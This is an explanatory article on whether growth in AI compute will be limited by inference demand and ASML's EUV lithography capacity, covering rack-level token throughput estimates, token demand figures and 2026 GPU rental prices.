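# Inference demand and lithography capacity as limits on the growth of AI compute

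## How does demand for AI services lead back to the machines that print chips?

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialised chips, whose supply depends on a small number of firms: Nvidia and a few other designers, one manufacturer in Taiwan (TSMC), three memory makers, and ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. For some years, AI companies have wanted more chips than they could get. In 2026 several analysts argued that the shortage would deepen because demand for running models was growing faster than the supply chain could expand, and that from about 2028 growth in AI compute would depend on how many machines ASML can build.

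Compute is used for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model does its tasks well. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Both take more computing power as models get bigger. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Lennart Heim, a former head of compute research at the RAND Corporation, says the increase for inference was underreported for years.

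AI developers also run inference for their own work. When an Anthropic engineer has the company's model Claude write code for the next Claude, for example, the inference runs on chips that could have served paying customers. Here, "serving" means only inference for customers, and "research compute" covers experiments, training runs and a developer's internal use of its own models.

### From a request to a wafer

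When a programmer asks an AI coding tool to fix a bug, the model reads the request as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and writes its answer one token at a time. If the tool is an agent, a system that works through many steps by itself, a single instruction can set off a long series of answers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the move from answering queries to agentic work was causing another step up in token use, and with it in demand for advanced silicon.

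A large model does not fit on one chip. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes how this applies to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. The compressed weights take up 500 gigabytes, but each Nvidia chip in the example holds under 200, so the model runs on a rack of 72 chips that serves hundreds of users at once. At each step of generating text, moving the weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic takes longer than the arithmetic itself. AI chips therefore need unusually fast memory as well as fast processors.

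The developer usually rents the rack from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or CoreWeave, under a contract that may run for six months or five years. The spot price is the price of renting a chip immediately, without a long contract.

People in the industry measure data centres by electric power. A gigawatt of AI compute is the quantity of chips and supporting equipment that draws one gigawatt. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a gigawatt can run somewhat under a million chips, since cooling and networking also use power. Dylan Patel estimated in an interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that OpenAI and Anthropic each had roughly two to two and a half gigawatts in March 2026. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centres and chip factories and sells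 the data.

Power is a poor measure of output, since each generation of chips does more work per watt. Analysts therefore also count in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, the company's flagship chip of 2022. This unit compares chips by raw arithmetic, but their performance can differ far more when they serve a model. According to Dylan Patel, Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, is two or three times better than its predecessor in arithmetic but performs about twenty times better when serving two Chinese models at 100 tokens a second. Counting in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how fast inference capacity is growing.

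It also matters whether a figure describes the stock (all AI compute installed to date) or the additions in one period. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped a total of about 20 million chips by late 2025. The capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing 2.5 times a year.

Each unit in the rack is a package of several pieces of silicon. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design the processors, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component, sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's method is called CoWoS.

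Processors and memory are both made on wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Many chips are made together on each wafer, so factories count their output in wafers. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's 3-nanometre node, N3, has smaller, more densely packed transistors than its 5-nanometre node, though the names no longer measure any physical length. Historically, TSMC did not add capacity to a node once it had reached its planned size. In April 2026, Wei announced that the company was breaking with that practice for N3, citing AI demand.

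In a fab, or chip factory, the wafer goes through thousands of steps that add and remove material. Between these steps, it returns repeatedly to a lithography machine, which marks where the next material should go. Dylan Patel counts about 70 of these visits for an N3 wafer, each with its own pattern. About 20 of them require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the other layers, and ASML expects this split to last for many years (*EUV lithography systems*).

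### What an EUV machine does

Lithography is a form of projection. According to ASML's *Lithography principles*, light picks up a pattern from a mask, the master copy of one layer of the chip. Optics shrink the pattern and focus it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The wafer then moves slightly, and the machine prints the pattern again beside the first copy.

The smallest feature a machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light. It is roughly k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics can collect, and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process, in practice around 0.3. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, so λ / NA is 143 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives 41 nanometres. ASML quotes resolutions of 38 nanometres for DUV and 13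 for EUV. A chipmaker can get below 38 nanometres with DUV by splitting one layer over several exposures, but this takes more machine time.

ASML's *Light & lasers* describes how a generator produces EUV light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The generator shoots droplets of molten tin, 25 thousandths of a millimetre wide, at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off the EUV light. ASML says this happens 50,000 times a second, while *The light behind the digital age*, from ZEISS, the German company that makes the optics, gives a figure of 60,000. ZEISS puts the plasma's temperature at about 220,000°C, nearly forty times that of the sun's surface.

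Air and glass both absorb EUV light. The whole path therefore lies in a vacuum and, as ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* explains, the machine has mirrors where a DUV machine has lenses. No single material reflects much EUV light either. The mirrors carry up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Molybdenum reflects a little of the light and silicon lets most of it through, writes Paul van Gerven of the trade publication Bits&Chips, and the many weak reflections reinforce one another. (In the interview Dylan Patel, speaking from memory, names molybdenum and ruthenium, and three laser hits per droplet where ASML and ZEISS both describe two. Neither detail bears on his argument.)

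An EUV mirror reflects at most 70 percent of the light that hits it. Ten reflections would leave less than 3 percent, so the source has to be very bright for enough light to reach the wafer. The source's power also limits how many wafers a machine can expose in an hour. Hofman (2022) recounts in *Making EUV*, a company history, that ASML struggled for years to reach 250 watts, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour.

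A large collector mirror gathers the light from the plasma and passes it to a set of mirrors that even it out and direct it at the mask. The mask reflects the pattern onward, and more mirrors shrink it onto the wafer. According to ASML's specification, a standard machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, about the size of a postage stamp, and it takes dozens of such areas to cover a wafer. An EUV pass is one exposure of a whole wafer.

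### How long each stage takes to expand

Data centres take less than a year to build, and Amazon has built one in eight months, according to Dylan Patel. A fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Wei gave both figures on the April call and said there are no shortcuts, though TSMC is using partial ones by converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work and getting more wafers out of existing lines. These measures add little capacity at short notice. When Google asked TSMC for more wafers in late 2025, it learned, by Patel's reconstruction, that it could have perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026.

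TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reported in July 2026 that an EUV machine arrives more than a year after it is ordered. Assembly and testing in ASML's clean rooms took only about 22 weeks of that time, and the company was trying to shorten this period. ASML then takes the machine apart, flies it to the customer, and reassembles and retests it there.

A chipmaker that orders a fab and its machines on the same day can expect the machines to be ready first, so lead time alone would not make ASML the bottleneck. ASML could still be the bottleneck if it cannot build enough machines each year, because every machine depends on parts that very few suppliers can make. In 2022, when ASML was trying to increase output from 40 machines a year to about 60, Hofman attributed the main difficulty to the suppliers.

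### The argument in four claims

Dylan Patel set out the supply side of the argument in March 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, his roommate at the time. Dwarkesh Patel took up the argument himself later that year and put more weight on the price of compute. Epoch AI approached the subject through measurements of supply and demand. The three sources are not fully independent, because Epoch AI calibrated its estimate of inference capacity on test data from Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis.

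Put together, their argument makes four claims, each of which can be true or false:

1. Demand for inference grows faster than the supply of compute to meet it.
2. The marginal price of compute, meaning what a buyer pays for one more chip-hour now, therefore rises.
3. By about 2028 to 2030, EUV lithography becomes the binding limit on new compute: its shortage sets total output, and more of any other input adds nothing.
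4. AI progress slows as a result.

On claim 1, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It called these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large their models are. The claim also makes sense only if it means that demand outgrows supply at today's prices. Customers cannot use tokens that no one produces, so any excess demand must lead to higher prices, rationing or a switch to smaller models. Epoch AI expected access to the best models to become more expensive and customers to use small models more.

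Claim 2 is about the marginal price because the average price changes slowly. A developer three years into a five-year contract still pays the old rate, while a rival whose contract has just run out pays the new one. Whether the new rate rises or falls depends on how scarce chips are. Dylan Patel argues that with unlimited supply, each better chip would push down the rent on older ones. In a shortage, the rent on an old chip depends on how much a buyer can earn with it, which rises as models improve.

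Dylan Patel gives the date for claim 3 as "by 2028 or 2029", while the date in the interview's chapter heading is 2030. He estimates that a gigawatt of new AI chips requires about three and a half EUV machines, and that ASML will go from making about 70 machines a year to a little over 100 by 2030. Compute would still grow under such a limit, because each year's machines add to those already in use, but it would grow more slowly than buyers want. Dwarkesh Patel raises the objection that people had repeatedly predicted that a shortage of some input would stop AI compute from scaling, first packaging a couple of years earlier and then power, and the industry had found ways around these shortages. Dylan Patel replies that those supply chains were simpler and quicker to expand, and that AI chip production can no longer grow by taking over capacity from phones and PCs as it did before.

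Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes the mechanism behind claim 4. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Once the top developers hold most of the world's compute, theirs can grow only about as fast as total production, and Epoch AI thinks this could slow the gains in what models can do. A lasting shortage of memory or money would have the same effect as a shortage of lithography capacity, so claim 4 could be true even if claim 3 is false. Claim 4 could also turn out false despite claim 3 being true, if developers learned to use each chip efficiently enough to make up for the slower growth in compute.

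## How fast is demand for inference growing, and how much can today's chips serve?

The two growth rates behind the first claim, tenfold a year for demand and 3.4-fold for supply, come from a study Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla wrote for Epoch AI in May 2026. The supply figure is firmer because analysts have decent data on chip sales and specifications, which let Emberson and Sevilla calculate how many tokens the hardware should produce. They had to use proxies for demand because nobody publishes a count of how many tokens the world wants.

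They supposed that every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 served only Kimi K2.6. Those 3.4 million chips fill about 48,000 racks and provide roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 was the strongest open model at the time, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 on Epoch AI's capability index. Its dimensions are public, unlike those of the leading closed models.

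### What a rack does with a request

Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole request at once. For each token it computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The rack stores these in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model does not have to process the same text again. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each step uses the whole cache and adds one entry to it.

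In both stages the rack has to do arithmetic and move data between memory and the processors. The two kinds of work can largely overlap, so Epoch AI takes the time for a stage to be whichever is longer:

time = max(arithmetic time, data-movement time)

For example, a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 might receive a request of 8,000 tokens and generate an answer of 1,000. Each token uses only 32 billion of the model's trillion weights, because the model is a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts of which each token uses a few. Each weight used requires one multiplication and one addition per token. Attention, the operation that relates a token to the ones before it, adds more arithmetic, and its share grows with the length of the text. In total, prefill, the processing of the request before the answer is generated, takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request. The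 rack also has to read all 500 gigabytes of weights, which takes 0.9 milliseconds at 576 terabytes a second, but it reads them only once for all the requests it processes together. For a hundred requests, the arithmetic therefore takes about 100 milliseconds, while reading the weights still takes about 1 millisecond.

In decode, by contrast, reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic. The model writes one token at a time, so the rack has to read the weights again for each of the answer's thousand tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds in total. At each step, the rack also reads every user's cache, which averages about 265 megabytes, but does the arithmetic for only one new token per user.

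The number of requests that a rack handles together is the batch size, B. In milliseconds, the times for a full cycle are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
| Both | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

(Epoch AI gives the arithmetic for decode as 0.3 × B at one point and 0.5 × B in the sum. The table follows the sum.)

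The bottom row matters because operators use chunked prefill. The processors mostly wait for memory during decode, so operators run the next batch's prefill on them at the same time. The cycle then takes as long as the larger of the two totals.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* compares batching to putting several passengers on one bus. The 868 milliseconds are the bus's travel time, which is the same for one passenger as for several hundred. With 100 requests, the cycle takes 919 milliseconds and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. Output rises to roughly 667,000 tokens a second when B reaches about 870, where the two totals are equal. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, so a rack with 1,740 requests generates no more tokens a second than one with 870, and each user gets them at half the speed.

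These are ideal speeds, but the same trade-off appears in tests. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the industry consortium MLCommons published in November for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 48,928 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens a second, but each user received 161. (Output depends heavily on the model and the length of the requests, so these totals are a poor check on Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6.) In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a lecture on the mathematics of serving models, Dwarkesh Patel mentions that some coding tools offer a fast mode. Using a smaller batch is one way to provide it. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, about what Kimi's developer, Moonshot, delivers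 through its own service.

### Guessing ahead

Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the main model checks them in a single pass. Each correct guess saves one read of the weights from memory. Checking several tokens at once takes more arithmetic, so the method helps only while memory bandwidth is the limit. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about 3 times for decode and 1.6 to 2 times for prefill and decode together, since prefill does not benefit.

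Newer models often have the guessing built in, as extra output layers that predict several tokens ahead, and this can save much more at high speeds. According to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), this multi-token prediction cut the cost on a GB300 system from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens when each user received 150 tokens a second. This roughly twentyfold saving is much larger than the threefold gain because guessing lets the operator serve many more users per batch at that speed, which otherwise requires very small batches.

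With these methods included, Epoch AI's formula gives about 610,000 tokens a second for the rack (640,000 in a later passage). Real systems are slower because chips never reach their advertised arithmetic speed and lose time passing results to one another. To correct for this, Emberson and Sevilla fitted three parameters to 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. The runs used Kimi K2.5, a model with the same architecture. In the best fit, chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

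That lowers the rack's estimated throughput to about 400,000 tokens a second, almost exactly 65 percent of 610,000, as expected for a full rack limited by arithmetic. The correction could well be too small. The uncorrected formula overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average, though by less in the runs with high throughput. But the largest Kimi runs used systems much smaller than a full 72-chip rack, so the 400,000 is an extrapolation. If full racks fell short of the uncorrected estimate by the average factor, the figure would be nearer 130,000.

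### What all the racks could serve

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for GB300 racks, which have half as much arithmetic again, and for longer requests. Requests of 25,000 tokens are typical of coding agents, and a long coding session can exceed 128,000. For the world's Blackwell chips together, with answers of 1,000 tokens throughout, it found:

- 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens
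- 6 billion for requests of 25,000
- 500 million for requests of 128,000

For every person on earth, this comes to somewhere between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month.

Output falls fortyfold while requests become only sixteen times longer, mainly because the rack processes more input for each token it generates. The chips process about 180 billion input and output tokens a second with the shortest requests and 65 billion with the longest. The rest of the fall is due to attention, whose total computation grows with the square of the request's length. At 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch size of 130 instead of 870.

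Epoch AI projected supply from the growth in the world's total chip resources, with arithmetic throughput growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower-growing resource limits growth in the long run. For a fixed model size, Epoch AI projected that inference capacity would grow about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long requests.

### How many tokens the world uses

Google had recently said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, including the summaries in its search engine. The research newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI read both counts as growing around tenfold a year, which is where the demand figure comes from.

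The third proxy is an extrapolation from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Assuming 25 input tokens for every output token, that is about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, which would buy 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The world has around 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If all of those daily users used as many tokens as Meta's employees, they would need some 200 million output tokens a second. If they each spent $300 a day on Kimi K2.6, they would need 4 billion a second.

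The top of that range is generous. It assumes that 14 million people each spend the most that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend, every day, on a cheap model. But the estimate leaves out everyone who is not a software engineer, and agents can run unattended.

### Does the world already want more than it can have?

The counts from Google and Exponential View almost certainly combine input and output tokens, while Epoch AI's capacity figures are for output alone. To compare them one has to split the counts. Epoch AI does this for Google: at eight input tokens per output token, 1.2 billion becomes about 130 million a second, a tiny fraction of 20 billion. For the world total it concludes only that the chips could cope with short and medium requests. That is too cautious. Splitting Exponential View's 5 billion in the same way, at each length of request, gives:

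| Request length | Capacity, output tokens per second | World use, as output tokens per second | Capacity ÷ use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 36 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 31 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 13 |

Epoch AI makes the same slip with the engineers, writing that the chips would struggle to serve them all at 128,000 tokens per request but calculating their demand at 25,000 tokens per request. At the longer length, far fewer of Meta's 60 trillion tokens are output, so 14 million engineers working at Meta's rate would need about 30 million output tokens a second, well under the 500 million available.

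So the newest 40 percent of the world's chips could have produced every token in use many times over, if all those tokens had come from a model like Kimi K2.6. If demand grew tenfold a year and supply grew 3.4-fold, a 13-fold margin of capacity over demand at the end of 2025 would last until the spring of 2028, and a 36-fold margin would last about a year longer.

The size of the models partly explains why companies complain of shortage now. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5's output as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6's. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price was markup and that Moonshot sold near cost, which would make GPT-5.5 almost four times as expensive to serve. If all tokens were that expensive to serve, capacity would fall from 13 times demand to about three times, and to less than twice demand if half the chips were busy with training and research. But many of the tokens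 in the world total must come from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6, especially those in search summaries. Depending on the average model size, the ratio of capacity to demand could be ten times larger or smaller.

The calculation pools all the chips, but Epoch AI's study of who uses AI compute found that much of the world's AI compute does not belong to the developers whose models people most want to use. Anthropic can run short of chips while others are used to rank products in an online shop. The best models can therefore be in short supply even when the world has more chips than it needs in total, and their developers can end the shortage only by renting chips that would otherwise go to other users.

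### Is demand really growing tenfold?

The case for a crunch then rests on growth, and Google's own token counts show slower growth than the headline tenfold rate. Google reported 980 trillion tokens a month in June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion in October, according to the technology site The Decoder, which pointed out that growth had slowed. Epoch AI cites 1.2 billion tokens a second for the following spring, or a little over 3.1 quadrillion a month. That is a 3.2-fold rise in 9 to 11 months, or about 3.5 to 5 times a year. The rate depends heavily on the starting month. June's total was more than double May's, so starting one month earlier makes the rate more than twice as high. For that reason, I would not put much weight on the tenfold trend.

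The Decoder's other objection is that a token count measures computing effort more than use. A model that reasons at length before it answers consumes more tokens for the same question. This is less of a problem when estimating demand for chips, because chips have to supply that effort. But the count can rise without any customer asking for more, and providers can reduce it when chips are scarce.

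Prices fell as token use grew. GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 had at launch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. People buy more when prices fall, so some of the growth would not have happened at constant prices. Subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee pay nothing extra per token until they reach their usage limit.

Efficiency is harder to account for because it can both reduce and increase demand for compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. A customer who is happy with last year's quality can switch to a smaller model and use far less compute for the same number of tokens. If the average token took a fifth as much compute to produce, a tenfold rise in tokens would require only twice the compute. But cheaper tokens also make new uses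 worthwhile, and Gundlach and colleagues observe that much of the progress on hard benchmarks has come from using more costly models. Coding customers especially tend to want the best model available.

### Counting agents instead of arithmetic

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which scores a chip by how many agent requests it can serve at once. Li then applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that, between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold for agent work but only 2.6-fold in raw 8-bit arithmetic.

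The index is based on a model of one demanding workload, which the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request has 262,000 tokens already cached and adds about 1,000 new ones. The score accounts for a chip's arithmetic speed, the size and speed of its memory, the speed of its links to other chips, and whether it can calculate with low-precision numbers. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, scores eight times as high as the H200, the last major chip of the previous generation, and this lead is far larger than its lead in arithmetic. Blackwell chips therefore supplied about 73 percent of the world's capacity for agents in mid-2026 but half of its arithmetic capacity.

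The cached tokens are the main difference from the May study. An agent sends the same conversation back to the model at every step, with a little added each time. SemiAnalysis found that agent traffic reuses so much earlier text that moving and storing the cache becomes a central problem for the operator. Epoch AI's May model assumed a full prefill for every request, so its figure of 500 million tokens a second for long requests is probably too low for agents. Caching removes most of the prefill but fills up memory. At Kimi K2.6's rate of 280 megabytes per 8,000 tokens, a conversation of 262,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes, and a GB200 rack can hold about 1,400 of them.

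Few requests are that long. Nvidia reports that they average about 27,000 tokens in AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions. The index may therefore give memory more weight than typical agent work would. It also leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI checked the index against a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. Such a shortfall would affect the growth rate if it were worse on newer chips, but not if it were constant. The published range of 4.2 to 5.1 doesn't account for this, because it covers only uncertainty about which chips were sold.

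### How much of the gap is left?

If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 4.6-fold instead of 3.4-fold, demand outgrows supply by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9. The 13-fold margin would then last a little over three years instead of two and a half. If demand grows 3.5-fold to 5-fold a year, the pace of Google's count since June 2025, there would be hardly any gap.

The 4.6-fold growth in the stock's agent capacity is unlikely to last, though. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock will also settle at about 3.3-fold a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's May figure. The switch to Blackwell brought an eightfold gain per chip, while Epoch AI expects a gain of about 2.2-fold from GB300 to Vera Rubin.

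Demand for agents may also be growing faster than demand for tokens in general. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That rate cannot last a year, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase, and researchers at an AI company do not pay those prices. Google's cloud revenue grew more slowly, by 82 percent in the year to mid-2026, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, who cited strong demand for AI. That figure includes ordinary cloud services, and it reflects what Google could supply as well as what customers wanted.

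Software could offset much of the slowdown in hardware. Nvidia says it raised the output of one GB300 system 2.7-fold in six months on the model DeepSeek-R1 through software improvements alone, The Decoder reports. Such gains are easiest when a chip is new, and Nvidia chose which result to advertise. But neither of Epoch AI's growth rates includes software improvements, and even if software only doubled output each year, 3.3-fold growth would become 6.6-fold. Demand for the best models is probably outgrowing the supply of chips to run them, but by much less than comparing ten with 3.4 suggests.

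## What is the marginal price of compute, and has it risen?

If demand for the best models is outgrowing the supply of chips to run them, the price of an extra chip-hour should rise. The average price is a poor measure of this because most buyers agreed their rates long ago. Dylan Patel says that more than 98 percent of the compute at CoreWeave, one of the larger companies that rent out AI chips, is on terms of over three years. If the price of the rest doubled, CoreWeave's average price would rise by only about 2 percent, but a customer who needed chips that day would pay twice as much.

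The average price of compute catches up with the marginal price faster than in most industries because the fleets grow so quickly. A company that doubles its fleet within a year rents out half of it at recent prices. Those prices can still be a year old, because large buyers sign contracts well before the chips are running.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the rental market by length of contract. AI developers dominate the four- and five-year deals, which often cover 50 or 100 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips. Smaller developers and startups mostly sign for one to three years. Cloud companies rent out the remaining capacity on demand or for under three months. SemiAnalysis regards the one-year contract as the most sensitive indicator of a shortage, because customers crowded out by the big deals turn to it. A startup that wants 64 chips and a developer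 that wants 100,000 on one fast network are in different markets, so there is more than one marginal price.

### What an old chip is worth

Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own, if the owner spreads the cost of the chip, its server, the network and the data centre over five years. A typical contract in 2024 paid around $2, which left 60 cents, or 30 percent, as gross margin. (Patel says 35 percent.)

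One way to predict the H100's future rent is from the cost of doing the same work on a newer chip. Every two years or so, Nvidia triples or quadruples performance and raises the price by 50 to 100 percent. By this reasoning, the H100 should rent for $1 an hour in 2026, when Blackwell chips are in wide use, and $0.70 in 2027, when their successor, Rubin, is. Both rents are well below the cost of owning an H100. According to SemiAnalysis, most market observers still expected something like this in autumn 2025 and criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years.

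Alternatively, the chip can be valued by what it can earn with today's models. An H100 produces more tokens a second with GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, than it did with GPT-4, because GPT-5.4 uses fewer of its weights for each token. The tokens are also worth more. Dylan Patel guesses that GPT-4 could have brought in tens of billions of dollars at most, and GPT-5.4 more than a hundred billion. Open models also create demand for old chips. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper from Ornn, a company that tracks compute prices, found that the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model.

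The two approaches are compatible. A buyer will pay no more than the chip can earn, and no more than the price of the cheapest available substitute. In early 2026, Blackwell capacity was largely sold out, and some AI developers signed up for another two or three years of H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. That gave the owners a 42 percent margin on two-year-old chips.

Dylan Patel concluded that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. That may be true of what it can earn, but it is not true of its rent, according to his own firm's price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*:

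| Period | One-year contract, $ per hour (middle half of prices) | Composite index, $ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | 5.78 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 3.60 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | – |

A one-year contract still cost less in April 2026 than in early 2023, but far more than the $1 that the price of newer chips would imply. The second comparison is the one that matters for Patel's argument.

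### The rise of 2026

The midpoint of the one-year range rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40 percent. The composite index, which gives most weight to the largest cloud companies, hardly moved. Cloud companies usually keep on-demand prices fixed for months, so in a shortage the chips run out before the price changes. On-demand H100s were sold out from February, so buyers could no longer learn much from the posted price.

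SemiAnalysis, which also arranges some rentals, reported that chips were hard to find that spring. Half the providers it asked for just 64 H100s or H200s were sold out. Customers with on-demand chips would not give them back, and some sublet part of their clusters. On Amazon's spot market, customers competed to pay $14 an hour for a B200, an early Blackwell chip.

Higher demand was only part of the reason rents rose. Memory prices had risen sharply, and server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had increased. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled planned clusters, which limited the supply of compute. A rise in rents therefore does not by itself show that demand is outgrowing what factories can make.

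Buyers did not seem to expect the shortage to pass quickly. If they expected rents to fall soon, long contracts should cost less per hour than on-demand rental. Silicon Data (2026), another firm that tracks compute prices, found in April that long contracts were barely cheaper than on-demand rental, and some were more expensive. The firm concluded that buyers were paying for certainty.

Spot prices seem to have started rising after contract prices did, although the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) holds that the spot market leads contract prices. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says spot prices bottomed in February and had risen more than 40 percent by the time he wrote. Digital Citizen (2026) reports that the H100 rose from just under $2 an hour at the start of the year to nearly $3, and the B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

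Rents for the newer chips then rose faster. Between January and late October, rents rose 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Ornn data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The H200 has essentially the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its larger increase suggests that buyers were paying largely for memory, as one would expect if agents with long conversations were driving demand.

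These figures come from different samples, and the choice of sample matters a good deal. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which uses the consultancy AIMultiple's data on posted prices at 75 providers, shows a much smaller rise for older chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for still older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but part of that jump may only reflect which chips and providers were listed each month. In December S&P Global Energy, which has long published reference prices for power and gas, launched daily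 price assessments for four Nvidia chips, saying that the cost of comparable capacity was hard to evaluate.

### Renting from SpaceX

SpaceX owns the data centres behind Elon Musk's chatbot Grok and rents out part of them to competitors. Google reportedly pays SpaceX about $900 million a month to rent 110,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, or roughly $11 per chip-hour. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that this was about twice the spot price at the time.

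The gap with long-term prices was even wider. In March, he and Dylan Patel had put the rent on a gigawatt of AI compute at $10 to 13 billion a year. Google's chips draw about 0.23 gigawatts at SemiAnalysis's ratio of 24,000 GB300s to 50 megawatts, so Google is paying around $47 billion a year per gigawatt. This figure is rough because some of the chips are GB200s, but by this estimate, capacity at short notice costs around four times the usual rate.

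Scarcity explains only part of that. Large AI developers need a supplier they can trust with their models' weights and their customers' data, and they need many chips on one network, which the spot market does not offer. *AI算力市場變天？*, from the Taiwanese news site NOWnews, reports that SpaceX's customers can also cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period. A five-year tenant pays less partly because it takes on the risk that rents will fall.

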